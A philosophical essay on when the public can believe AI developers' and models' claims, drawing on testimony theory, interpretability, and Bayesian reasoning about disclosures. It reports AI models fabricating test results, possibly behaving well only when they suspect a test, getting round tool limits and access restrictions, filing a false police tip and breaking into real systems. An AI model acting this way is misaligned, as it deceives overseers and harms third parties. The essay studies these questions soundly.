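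### What is left of the dispute

The claims that matter most here are a developer's reassurance about its own model and a model's assurance that its explanations are accurate, and there are reasons to doubt both. A non-reductionist who recognizes those reasons will want, as Fricker does, some reason independent of the speaker to believe the claim.

Reductionists and non-reductionists still differ over how much that reason to believe must establish. Suppose an inspector with full access confirms that Anthropic left out no unfavorable results, but does not repeat any measurements. If selective publication was the only reason for doubt, a non-reductionist may now believe the findings, because the presumption in their favor returns once that doubt is removed. A reductionist will also want evidence that the measurements are sound.

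The two views differ more over the inspector. A reductionist reader needs reasons to believe the inspector too, and may have trouble finding any. A non-reductionist can take the inspector's word unless there is reason to doubt it, such as a fee from Anthropic that depends on the result. This stops the regress of checkers at the first disinterested one, which is an advantage for a public that will never examine a model's activations itself.

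Both theories concern reliance on a speaker, as an article about ChatGPT in The Conversation points out. Such reliance falls short of full trust, because someone may be entitled to believe Anthropic's account of the browser game and still have no reason to count on the good will of the company or the model.

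## The view that trust depends on someone answering for the claim

The assurance view starts from the difference between believing a statement and believing the person who makes it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a reason to believe it that is unlike ordinary evidence.

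The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast between evidence and assurance with a fingerprint. A man's fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that he was there, whether or not he wanted to leave it, though it is worthless once the detective knows it was planted. An assurance supports a claim only because the speaker means it to, so it has to be deliberate, as a promise does.

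The activations in the browser-game session resemble a fingerprint, because the model did not produce them to inform anyone. Anthropic's statement in the system card that the model registered its own fabrication is an assurance, and readers receive only that statement, not the activations.

### Telling people things and letting them overhear

*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) distinguishes telling someone that something is true from merely asserting it in their presence. On this account, a speaker tells a listener something if and only if the listener recognizes that the speaker, in asserting it, intends this very recognition to give the listener access to an entitlement to believe it. The listener acquires this entitlement only by trusting the speaker, and other evidence can override it.

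If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he doesn't treat her word as any reason to believe it, he slights her. But if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamppost, she can't fairly complain, because he is doubting the watch. Similarly, a reader can doubt Anthropic's measuring tool without doubting that the company's researchers are honest.

People who are told something may also demand reasons for it, so speakers sometimes avoid telling. Hinchman imagines Stephen and Anna returning from a visit to her parents. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, but saying so would start a row, so he muses aloud that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna may come to believe it, but he hasn't told her anything he must defend. A developer could do the same by publishing reassuring excerpts from its interpretability tool's output without drawing a conclusion. If readers wrongly decided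 that the model was safe, the developer could reply that it had never said so.

In Hinchman's view, a speaker who says "don't take my word for it" and names a book still asserts the claim but no longer invites the listener to trust her. Anthropic can similarly direct readers to something they can check themselves for the open models whose trained tools it released, but not for Claude's activations.

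*The Assurance View of Testimony*, by Schmitt, quotes Moran as saying that whether an assurance is a good reason for belief depends on the speaker's sincerity and on whether they met their responsibilities in forming the belief. Schmitt thinks this weakens the comparison with promising. A careless promise still binds the person who made it, so the other person has good reason to rely on it, but a careless assurance gives no good reason for belief. Schmitt concludes that an assurance may give people a practical reason to trust a speaker, but does not by itself give them a reason to think the claim is true.

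That seems right. The model's activations are the same whether or not a company takes responsibility for a statement about them. If the company's assurance makes the statement more credible, it must be because the company takes more care over statements it will have to defend.

### Who stands behind a system card

The technical paper on Anthropic's tool has named authors, so a reader who doubts its account of the arithmetic example knows whom to ask. Anthropic issues its system cards in the company's name, so the assurance in a card might come from the researchers who took the measurements, the managers who approved the wording, or the company itself. If each of them assumed that someone else was answering for it, the assurance might come from nobody in particular.

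Philosophers disagree about whether groups can testify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 2002 report by the 47-member UN Population Commission. The members had divided up the research without comparing findings, so until the report came out, none of them believed, or had grounds to believe, the statements that combined their results. Yet the commission seems to have testified to those statements. This case is difficult for summativists, who understand a group's testimony in terms of its members' testimony. Non-summativists accept that a group can testify to something when none of its members does. In a related dispute, deflationists reduce a group's testimony to that of some individual, possibly a spokesperson, while inflationists think the group itself can testify.

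Inflationism has practical advantages if the question is who will answer for a claim. A company can publish corrections, respond to questions and pay damages after everyone who worked on a card has left. When Anthropic removed a misattributed quotation from its April card, readers did not need to know which employee had put it there.

A company may also assert something that some of its staff do not believe. Suppose half of an interpretability team thinks "awareness" is the right word for the browser-game readings, and the other half thinks it claims too much. If the company writes "awareness" in the card and leaves out the disagreement, the card is incomplete, but the company has not necessarily lied. Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist biology teacher, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests why. The teacher, Stella, has read the textbooks and teaches evolution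 without believing in it, and her pupils plausibly come to know what she teaches. A press officer who thought interpretability was nonsense could pass on a sound finding in the same way.

Stella's pupils learn the truth because the textbooks are right. A company's assurance depends instead on how the company decides what to publish. If the managers who approved the card had asked the team, and would have changed the wording in response to good objections, the assurance would be sincere enough. If they kept the word to impress customers, knowing that most of the team rejected it, the assurance would be insincere, even if one enthusiast on the team believed it.

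### Whether a model can stand behind its words

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that when a model explains itself, nobody is giving an assurance.

1. Asserting something is an action, and a speaker who performs it becomes responsible for justifying the claim to others.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions.
3. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, and what they produce is not testimony.
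4. Either a human being vouches for a machine's output, or the output is worthless as evidence.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the second step by arguing that machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that let people recognize remorse or suffering. They add that readers can accept this step for other reasons, as most writers on AI ethics do. To explain the third step, they use Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A person who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. But the parrot has not made a claim, and nobody can blame it for being wrong.

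The parrot example also shows that the fourth step is too strong if taken literally. A reliable squawk is evidence whether or not anyone vouches for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may watch a machine over time and form beliefs from its outputs, but they hold that person responsible for those beliefs. The fine over ChatGPT's invented court decisions fits this view, because the two lawyers who cited them had to pay it.

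A person can vouch for a machine without being able to explain it completely. According to Sparrow and Flenady, it may be enough that the person has a record of sound judgment and has observed the machine to be reliable. Nobody had vouched in this way for the statement "in my runs v2 wins decisively", which Anthropic later published as an example of fabrication.

On the other side, Freiman (2024) thinks the usual definitions of testimony leave out a way people now learn things every day. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* proposes a category called AI-testimony, with three conditions: the output must express a proposition, an AI must have generated and delivered it without direct human involvement, and the listener must experience it much as they would a person's testimony. Recorded train announcements and text messages that a phone reads aloud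 do not qualify, because a person composed them. Freiman also points out that philosophers already count some documents as testimony even though their authors never meant to testify, such as diaries published after the writer's death.

Freiman's account of AI-testimony poses only a limited challenge to the testimony gap. Freiman accepts that AI systems have no intentions and cannot be responsible for what they say, and holds the people and institutions behind them responsible instead. The account also gives little help in deciding what to believe, because it says a person gains knowledge from AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. That definition would make a chatbot's lucky guess a source of knowledge.

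Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that revising definitions this way does little to answer the important questions about AI. Bell prefers to keep the ordinary concept of testimony and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is only a model. This approach may work well for questions about reliability, but it works less well for assurance. A user misled by a human testifier can demand an explanation and hold them to it, whereas a chatbot will generate another answer that nobody stands behind.

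### Answering for a system that nobody fully understands

People can answer for an AI system only if they know enough about it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that they can. Scientists have to trust one another, because no member of a large team can check everything the others do. This kind of trust is possible only between people who can betray it and be held to account. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who built it. But many AI systems work in ways too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including their developers.

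Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When the patch was in view, the classifiers labeled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it, and the reason is not entirely clear. No one can take full, informed responsibility for such a system, so in her view the chain of trust breaks.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. People reasonably trust her even though she cannot list everything that influenced her judgment. Developers can offer similar grounds, for example by hiding the features that supposedly drove an answer and checking whether the system's performance gets worse. Peters also objects that Koskinen's view would let developers escape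 responsibility by pleading ignorance of their own systems. In a response Peters quotes, Koskinen says developers are still morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take informed responsibility.

Peters is more convincing about transparency, since no human scientist could explain every influence on a judgment. Peters also suggests that responsibility and trust come in degrees, which fits Anthropic's findings. Its researchers can answer with some confidence for the readings about the model's suspicion of being tested, which they checked by experiment, but with less confidence for the finding about the invented test run. Koskinen's worry still has some force, because the measuring tool is made from copies of the model. Researchers who vouch for its readings are relying on one system they do not fully understand for information about another.

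### The eavesdropper

Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view concerns someone who overhears a conversation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, yet your belief seems no better justified than hers, so the assurance seems to add no justification.

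A defender can point out that if the shop turns out to be closed, you can complain to your friend and ask why they said it was open, but Evelyn can't. You also relied on more than she did. Hinchman (2012) explains in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* that a person who trusts a speaker relies on the speaker's attitude to being relied on, while an eavesdropper relies only on the speaker. This shows that you have a relationship with your friend that Evelyn lacks, but not that your belief is more likely to be true than hers.

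The best reply seems to be that Evelyn benefits from the assurance your friend gave you. Your friend has reason to be careful because you can hold them to what they say, and Evelyn overhears the same careful statement. This explains why you and Evelyn are equally justified, without making the assurance useless. But the defender must then admit that an assurance works partly by improving the evidence, which Moran and Hinchman would resist.

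The public could benefit in the same way. Suppose a developer makes a statement about its model to a regulator that can demand the supporting data, and newspapers report it. Their readers are eavesdroppers, but they have more reason to believe the statement than if the developer had made it directly to them and nobody could demand the data.

### A signature and less data

On the assurance view, publishing more interpretability data would not by itself create trust. Readers who could check the data might learn more about the model, but they would be using the developer as a source of evidence, which doesn't require trusting the developer. Everyone else would have more claims to take on the developer's word.

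Suppose one developer releases thousands of its tool's outputs and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Another releases a single page, signed by its head of interpretability, which describes how the team searched the released model for signs of planned deception and reports that they found none. The signatory promises to answer outside researchers' questions and to withdraw the statement if it proves wrong. Although the second developer has published much less, it is the only one that has asked for readers' trust, and they know what it would have to retract.

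For Hinchman, a reader could reasonably accept that invitation without any evidence that the signatory was reliable, as long as the signatory is in fact trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence of untrustworthiness that the reader ought to have. A reader cannot confirm the first condition from the text, and the company's interest in reassuring its customers puts the second in doubt.

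A signature is also not enough without honesty, because the prospect of having to answer for a lie deters only people who expect someone to discover it. Even an honest signatory may be unable to vouch for the claim if colleagues did the work with a tool that none of them fully understands. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they could not vouch for. Having someone to blame would also give readers no better reason to believe the claim.

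Readers might reasonably believe even a developer they thought dishonest if an inspector could expose a false statement and exposure would harm the developer. They would be relying on the developer without trusting it, since they would have no reason to count on its good will or to believe its claims about anything the inspector could not examine.

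## The view that evidence open to inspection needs no trust in its source

On this view, once people can check evidence for themselves, it no longer matters who gave it to them. A valid geometry proof is still valid when it comes from a known liar. By the same reasoning, a reader who could examine the model's activations would not need a signature or an inspector.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) distinguishes verification from testimony. People can verify a mathematical proof or an experiment with transparent methods by inspecting it directly, so knowing its source adds nothing. When they can't inspect a claim, the speaker's expertise and motives are part of the evidence, and ignoring them would be a mistake.

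Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the same idea in terms of probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. But someone who already has the full argument learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

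In the same way, if a sprinkler runs only at night, learning that it is night raises the probability that the sidewalk is slippery. Once you know the sprinkler is on, knowing the hour doesn't change that probability further. Yudkowsky cautions that the reader has to be able to follow the argument, and that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence the argument leaves out.

### Where the curve seeds came from

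A recent success for this view concerns elliptic curves, which are equations used in cryptography. The US standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000. The main ones have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p), and a badly chosen b could in principle make the encryption easy to break. The value of b comes from running an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles data in a repeatable way. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds with no explanation. Because the NSA had put a backdoor in a different standard (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026), some people suspected that it had rigged these curves too.

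For years there was only testimony to go on. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he had forgotten the exact words. The curves help secure much of the web, and in 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find out where the seeds came from. Anthropic claimed it in October 2026 with an answer that Claude had found. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

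1. Read the time from the computer's clock, in seconds.
2. Use that number to start drand48, an ordinary random number generator.
3. Take the output 20 bytes at a time and try each block as a seed.
4. Reject any seed that gives an unsuitable curve, and move on to the next block.

Valsorda wrote his own program to do this. When it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd block it produces is the seed that NIST published for P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The match can't be luck. All the published seeds he lists turned up within about 7,000 blocks of their starting times. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so taking 7,000 blocks from each second would produce roughly 440 billion seeds. Since a seed is 160 binary digits long, the chance that an unrelated one would be among them is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

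Nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic to establish this. The seeds had been public since 2000, so Anthropic could not have altered them to fit, and anyone can run the program. The output would still match if a retired NSA employee had secretly given Anthropic the answer.

The check also reduces how much people need to trust the NSA. Two cryptographers had described a way to rig a curve that would have required about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had only about 2³⁰, even if it had been free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it. That rules out this method, but it does not prove that the curves have no weakness. Cook thinks Solinas acted in good faith and misremembered, in which case sincere testimony had misled people for years.

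Other parts of the story still rest on testimony. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that Claude needed less than 30 minutes and that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the joke theory. These are the claims that make Claude look impressive, and running Valsorda's program can't confirm either of them.

### What an interpretability finding would need

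For an interpretability finding to have the same standing, outsiders would need:

- the model's weights, without which they can't compute its activations;
- the measuring tool, in the trained version the researchers used, since retraining it from a different start can produce very different statements;
- the data, including the texts in which the researchers looked for the pattern and didn't find it;
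- a stated test that the finding could fail, such as a prediction that the signs of "fabrication awareness" will disappear when the model really has run the code;
- someone with the skill and computing power to carry out the test.

The browser-game finding falls far short of this. Outsiders have the tool's code but not the other materials, and Anthropic did not state a test of this kind.

The need for complete data is easy to underestimate. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced by considering its steps alone, without trusting the author. Some very strong mathematical evidence lacks this property. To test whether a large number is prime, one can pick smaller numbers at random and do a quick calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers will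 fail the test, so the chance that ten random picks all pass is less than one in a million. But a reader who sees ten passes has to trust that the author picked at random, because a dishonest author could have searched for ten numbers that pass.

Published examples of a model's internal states have the same weakness, because a reader can't tell how the company chose them. With the prime number, a doubtful reader can pick ten new numbers and repeat the test. Outsiders can do something similar with a model only if they have its weights.

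Outside researchers can check evidence about an open-weight model themselves. They can download the model, enter the same text and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. They can also try things the original researchers did not, such as rewording the text or suppressing a feature to see whether the answer changes. Because outside researchers could train a version of Anthropic's tool on an open model, they were able to find that it could score well while producing mostly false statements.

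Inspecting a model's weights can't answer every question about it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue that access to a model's internals lets auditors attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further, but they also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Someone who finds a suspicious feature in an open model may not be able to tell whether the developer put it there on purpose.

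With a closed model, outsiders can at best repeat the analysis on a different model. Finding fabrication awareness in an open model would show that the phenomenon exists, which would make Anthropic's finding more plausible. Outsiders still could not tell whether Anthropic had described its own model correctly.

### Running the model instead of looking inside it

Outsiders may not need to see inside the model. Shen argues in *Trust in AI* (2022) that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run a model freely is both. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with pacemakers check their pulse at first but gradually stop.

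Shen uses the term "contract" for what someone wants to trust a model to do. The contract specifies the tasks, the kind of data the model will face, and what counts as success. Evaluating a model's trustworthiness means estimating the probability that it will fulfill the contract, given the evidence about its behavior. How much evidence people can gather depends on their level of access.

| Level | Access | What people can find out |
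|---|---|---|
| 0 | They don't know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | They know of it but can run it only to a limited extent | What some inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | They can run it at will but not see inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | They can run it at will and see inside | What it has learned and how it makes decisions |

A contract concerns behavior, so people at level 2 can test whatever it covers. Level 2 is therefore sufficient, and level 3 is not necessary. Shen also argues that insight into a model's workings is not sufficient, using the case of someone who has that insight but can't run the model. The insight might be enough for a very simple model. For a complex one, relying on it would be like approving a drug on theoretical grounds without a trial, or relying on a long program that nobody has ever run. For many real problems, people therefore need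 to be able to run the model.

This is a good argument about reliance. Shen treats AI as a tool, to which questions of honesty and good will don't apply, and says that when a company operates the tool, people also have to decide separately whether to trust the company. Thorough testing of a chatbot would not show what its developer had left out of a system card.

The claim that level 2 is sufficient has a more serious problem when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which also defends black-box testing, says that the test results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true of an electrocardiogram machine, which doesn't react to being tested. But Anthropic's tool detected signs that Claude sometimes recognizes when it is being tested. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected a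 test, its results could be identical to those of a model that always behaved well.

Shen could reply that a model always gives the same output for the same input once its random settings are fixed. If testers replay a real conversation word for word, nothing in the input marks it as a replay, so they will see what the model really does. But they can replay only situations that have already occurred. The dangerous case might be a new one, such as the first time a model gets control of something valuable, and testers would have to simulate it convincingly.

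Interpretability can help when a model may recognize that it is being tested, because internal signs of this are a reason to discount its good behavior. Shen accepts that inspecting a model's internals is especially useful for finding faults. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognize chocolate sauce, which is enough to predict that it will do badly on pictures of sauce without a spoon. So Shen seems right that inspecting internals can't replace testing, but wrong that testing is enough for models that may recognize tests.

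Most people don't have level 2 access. Shen assigns level 1 to someone who uses a closed model through a web app with usage limits. A person reading a system card gets conclusions drawn from level 3 access, but can't run the snapshot those conclusions describe.

### Finding no sign of deception

Even full access to a model may not support the conclusion people most want, that the model is not deceiving them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers may be able to find deception inside a model, but that failing to find it is weak evidence that there is none. A model can spread a single concept across many neurons, and current tools capture only part of what it computes. Models also seem to contain many odd rules and special cases alongside some tidy structure. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could rule out deception,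 and whether even 99.99% would be enough. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools miss them.

The curve seeds were much easier to check. To show where a seed came from, Anthropic needed to find only one starting time that produced it. Valsorda could also rule out a method of rigging, because he knew almost the whole procedure and could count the choices it allowed. Still, about half of the seeds that seemed suitable never appeared in the standard, and he couldn't explain why. Researchers who have all of a model's weights don't have a description of what it does that is nearly as short as the description of that procedure.

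One reply is that a search that finds nothing is some evidence that nothing is hidden, if the tool usually detects what is there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a plan, and that a tool would detect such a plan 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. With a detection rate of 20%, it falls only to about 8%. Researchers can estimate detection rates using models whose hidden behaviors they already know, and *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on such models. The rates might be much lower for a model that had developed its own plan and was trying to conceal it.

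Nanda responds by lowering the standard. Behavioral tests can't prove that deception is absent either, so he would use them alongside interpretability, hoping that one catches what the other misses. He is also unsure how much AI researchers might improve the tools. Combining the two methods is sensible for a developer deciding how to monitor a model, but it gives the public little reason to accept an unqualified statement that a model has no hidden aims.

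### Explaining the model and explaining the world

People may also want to know whether they can believe a model's claims about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that when a claim is about how something in the world works, there is not enough reason to believe it just because the model is usually right and researchers have correctly explained how the model works.

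In one case, AI models learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. They did well on X-rays set aside from the training data but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Explanations of their answers showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. These markers happened to predict the diagnosis because the X-rays of infected and healthy people had come from different sources. The explanations were faithful, but they did not distinguish a marker from a diseased lung, so people needed to know something about X-rays to tell the two apart.

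Better testing would have caught this mistake, but Oh and Jin think the problem would remain even for a model that was never wrong. Two models could give the same correct answers by different methods, only one of which resembled the process in the world. A perfect explanation of each model would describe its method, but neither the explanations nor the models' accuracy would show which method matched reality. Oh and Jin extend this point to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits.

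They accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by other means. Their argument also doesn't apply to many interpretability reports. "The model registered that it was inventing a test" is a claim about the model, so an accurate account of the model is enough to support it. The argument does apply when a developer presents evidence from inside its model as a reason to believe the model's medical or scientific claims. With the curve seeds, nobody needed to know how Claude had reached its answer, because Valsorda could compare the answer with the published seeds.

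### What inspection leaves to trust

Even if a developer let outsiders examine a model with every tool they wanted, the outsiders would still have to trust that it was the same model that customers use. A company can change a model after an inspection without anyone outside noticing. Downloading the weights solves this problem for people who run the model on their own computers, but not for those who use a version that a company hosts. Technical proof that the company is running a particular model could in principle solve it for them too.

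They would also be relying on the method. Two laboratories that run the same tool on the same activations will get the same sentences, whether or not they are true. Their agreement rules out the possibility that the developer made up its results, but the developer could still have been misled by a faulty tool. A different technique would be a better check, especially one with different weaknesses.

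Nearly everyone else would have to trust the inspectors. A reader of Valsorda's post who can't program has to trust Valsorda, even though Valsorda himself doesn't need to trust Anthropic about the seeds. Such a reader might ask a chatbot to assess the evidence, but chatbots don't always judge an argument on its merits. Loi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK.

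Open evidence still helps people who can't check it. Easwaran notes that mathematicians often take results from other fields on trust, but that when the proofs are transferable, they don't have to take any particular step on trust. If Valsorda were lying, any of thousands of programmers could expose him, including some who would want to embarrass him or Anthropic. A reader who knows this has a reason to believe him that doesn't depend on his character. But nobody outside Anthropic could expose a false statement about the activations in the browser-game session.

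## Whether a report can raise the credibility of its own source

A reader who can't examine a model, and knows of nobody independent who has, has only the developer's report to go on. The report may still be evidence about the developer, because honest and dishonest companies tend to publish different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several analyses of testimony that use probabilities to work out how a hearer can gain reasons to accept what a speaker says.

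The numbers here are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many AI developers are honest. Suppose that

- the model is safe with probability h;
- the developer is honest with probability r, whether or not the model is safe;
- an honest developer knows the truth and reports it;
- a dishonest developer always says "safe".

A developer says "safe" either because it is honest and has a safe model, which has probability rh, or because it is dishonest, which has probability 1 − r. Every developer with a safe model says "safe", so

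P(safe | "safe") = h / (rh + 1 − r)

An honest developer says "safe" only if its model is safe, so

P(honest | "safe") = rh / (rh + 1 − r)

If a reader is undecided about whether the model is safe (h = 0.5) and rather suspicious of the developer (r = 0.3), they would expect 30 of 100 such developers to be honest, 15 of them with safe models, and 70 to be dishonest, 35 of them with safe models. The 15 honest developers with unsafe models admit it, and the other 85 say "safe". Of those 85, 50 have safe models, so hearing "safe" should raise the reader's belief that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.59. But only 15 of the 85 are honest, so the reader's belief that the developer is honest should fall from 0.3 to 0.18.

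A developer's reassurance that its model is safe can make a reader believe the claim more and trust the developer less. It rules out only one possibility, that the developer is honest and the model is unsafe. Similarly, when a landlord says that a flat has never had damp, damp becomes a little less likely, because some landlords would have admitted it. The landlord also becomes less likely to be honest, because he didn't give the one answer that only an honest landlord would give.

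Now suppose that an inspector later proves the model safe. Of the 50 developers with safe models, 15 are honest, so belief in the developer's honesty only returns to 0.3, where it started. The developer earns no extra credit for having told the truth, because both kinds of developer would have called a safe model "safe". A hundred confirmed reassurances about a hundred safe models would not help either. This holds even though the reader has a real check, whereas Roxanne only tested her fuel gauge against itself.

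Honesty and safety may go together, since a company that is careful with the truth may also be careful with its models. Suppose 80% of honest developers have safe models and only 40% of dishonest ones do. Of 100 developers, 94 now say "safe", and 24 of those are honest, so belief in the developer's honesty still falls, though only from 0.30 to 0.26. If an inspector then proves the model safe, that belief rises to 24 out of 52, or 0.46. The developer's announcement contributed nothing to this gain. A reader who had heard only from the inspector would also have reached 0.46, because the evidence for the developer's honesty is that it built a safe model.

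### Admitting a fault

A developer that says "unsafe" does much better. In the original calculation only honest developers ever say it, so the admission proves honesty.

Real companies are less predictable. A dishonest one might admit a fault because it expects a leak or wants to look candid. Suppose that dishonest developers report their model as unsafe 10% of the time, whether or not it is. Of 100 developers, 15 honest ones and 7 dishonest ones now admit a fault, so the probability that a developer admitting a fault is honest rises to 15 out of 22, or 0.68. If an inspector confirms the fault, the probability rises to 0.81. Confirmation helps here because dishonest developers with unsafe models usually deny that they are unsafe.

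American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude secondhand statements, but they can admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

In this calculation, a report raises its source's credibility only if the probability that a dishonest source would make it is lower than the prior probability that its claim is true. Half of the models are unsafe, and dishonest developers call their model unsafe only 10% of the time, so admitting that a model is unsafe raises a developer's credibility. Claiming that a model is safe lowers it, because half of the models are safe and dishonest developers make that claim at least 90% of the time. If dishonest developers noticed that admissions raised credibility and began to make them half of the time, an admission would leave the developer's credibility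 at 0.3.

The gain in credibility carries over to later reports. If the developer whose credibility has risen to 0.68 says that its next model is safe, the reader's belief in that model's safety should rise from 0.5 to 0.77, compared with 0.60 for a developer that has never admitted anything. A dishonest developer therefore has a reason to admit to a problem in one model, since doing so can make its safety claims about the next model more believable.

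Honest sources can also be tempted to distort what they say. The economist Stephen Morris analyzed an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but is afraid of seeming biased. That fear gives the adviser a reason to lie, and if it is strong enough, the advice carries no information. A developer with a good model might similarly exaggerate a small fault to avoid seeming biased in the model's favor.

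### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, is unflattering. It describes four kinds of actions Claude took during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past a limit in its web tool.

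The case that drew most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026). Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The department processed none of them.

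Anthropic's disclosure of Claude's false tip is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest company would have been less likely to disclose it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it, so its decision to tell the police is fairly good evidence of candor.

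Publishing the report two days later is weaker evidence, because by then the police could have told everyone themselves. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved. It said that they had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves on the day the report came out.

Anthropic may also have expected some of this to come out anyway. Its employees could have talked, and the leading AI companies already had a memorandum of understanding with the government. Anthropic had also been preparing transcripts of an earlier group of incidents for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Even a dishonest company is better off confessing first if it expects to be exposed, so the more likely exposure was, the weaker the confession is as evidence of honesty.

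The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, after 72 days, and alerted the department nine days later, on October 7. The first delay is better evidence about Anthropic's competence than about its honesty, since it couldn't report an incident it hadn't noticed. The second is harder to interpret, because Anthropic may have been checking the facts or working out how to present them.

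The slow detection weakens one of the report's main claims, that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". A company that took ten weeks to notice a false murder tip may have missed others. A dishonest company would also have made this reassuring claim. The same applies to Anthropic's statement that its new detection tool blocked every case in the report, which shows only that the tool catches things the company already knew about. Readers can credit Anthropic for admitting what happened without relying on its assessment of the impact.

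Anthropic's handling of some more serious incidents seems to me better evidence of its honesty. In July it disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The Decoder reported that the company at first classified these incidents as operational errors rather than alignment failures, and argued that the models had reasonably taken the real systems for simulations. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic found it in overlooked transcripts that it came across while gathering material for METR.

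The new assessment also undercut the company's earlier excuse. Researchers altered a transcript so that it gave stronger signs that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic now called Claude's actions misaligned and released the transcript so that others could study it. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept its earlier explanation. The correction is a good reason to think better of Anthropic's candor, though it also makes the company's first reports look less reliable.

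After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no other case as severe. A dishonest company could have reported the same result, so that report is not evidence of Anthropic's honesty.

The October admission hurt Anthropic, which is another reason to believe it. The White House's task force on AI accused the company of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The Straits Times even listed the White House among the organizations affected, although Anthropic had said only that it had briefed the White House.

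But the task force also announced that AI companies must now disclose such incidents immediately. If the rule works, dishonest companies will report their incidents too, so an admission will show less about a company's character, though the public will learn more about its models. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to companies that failed to comply.

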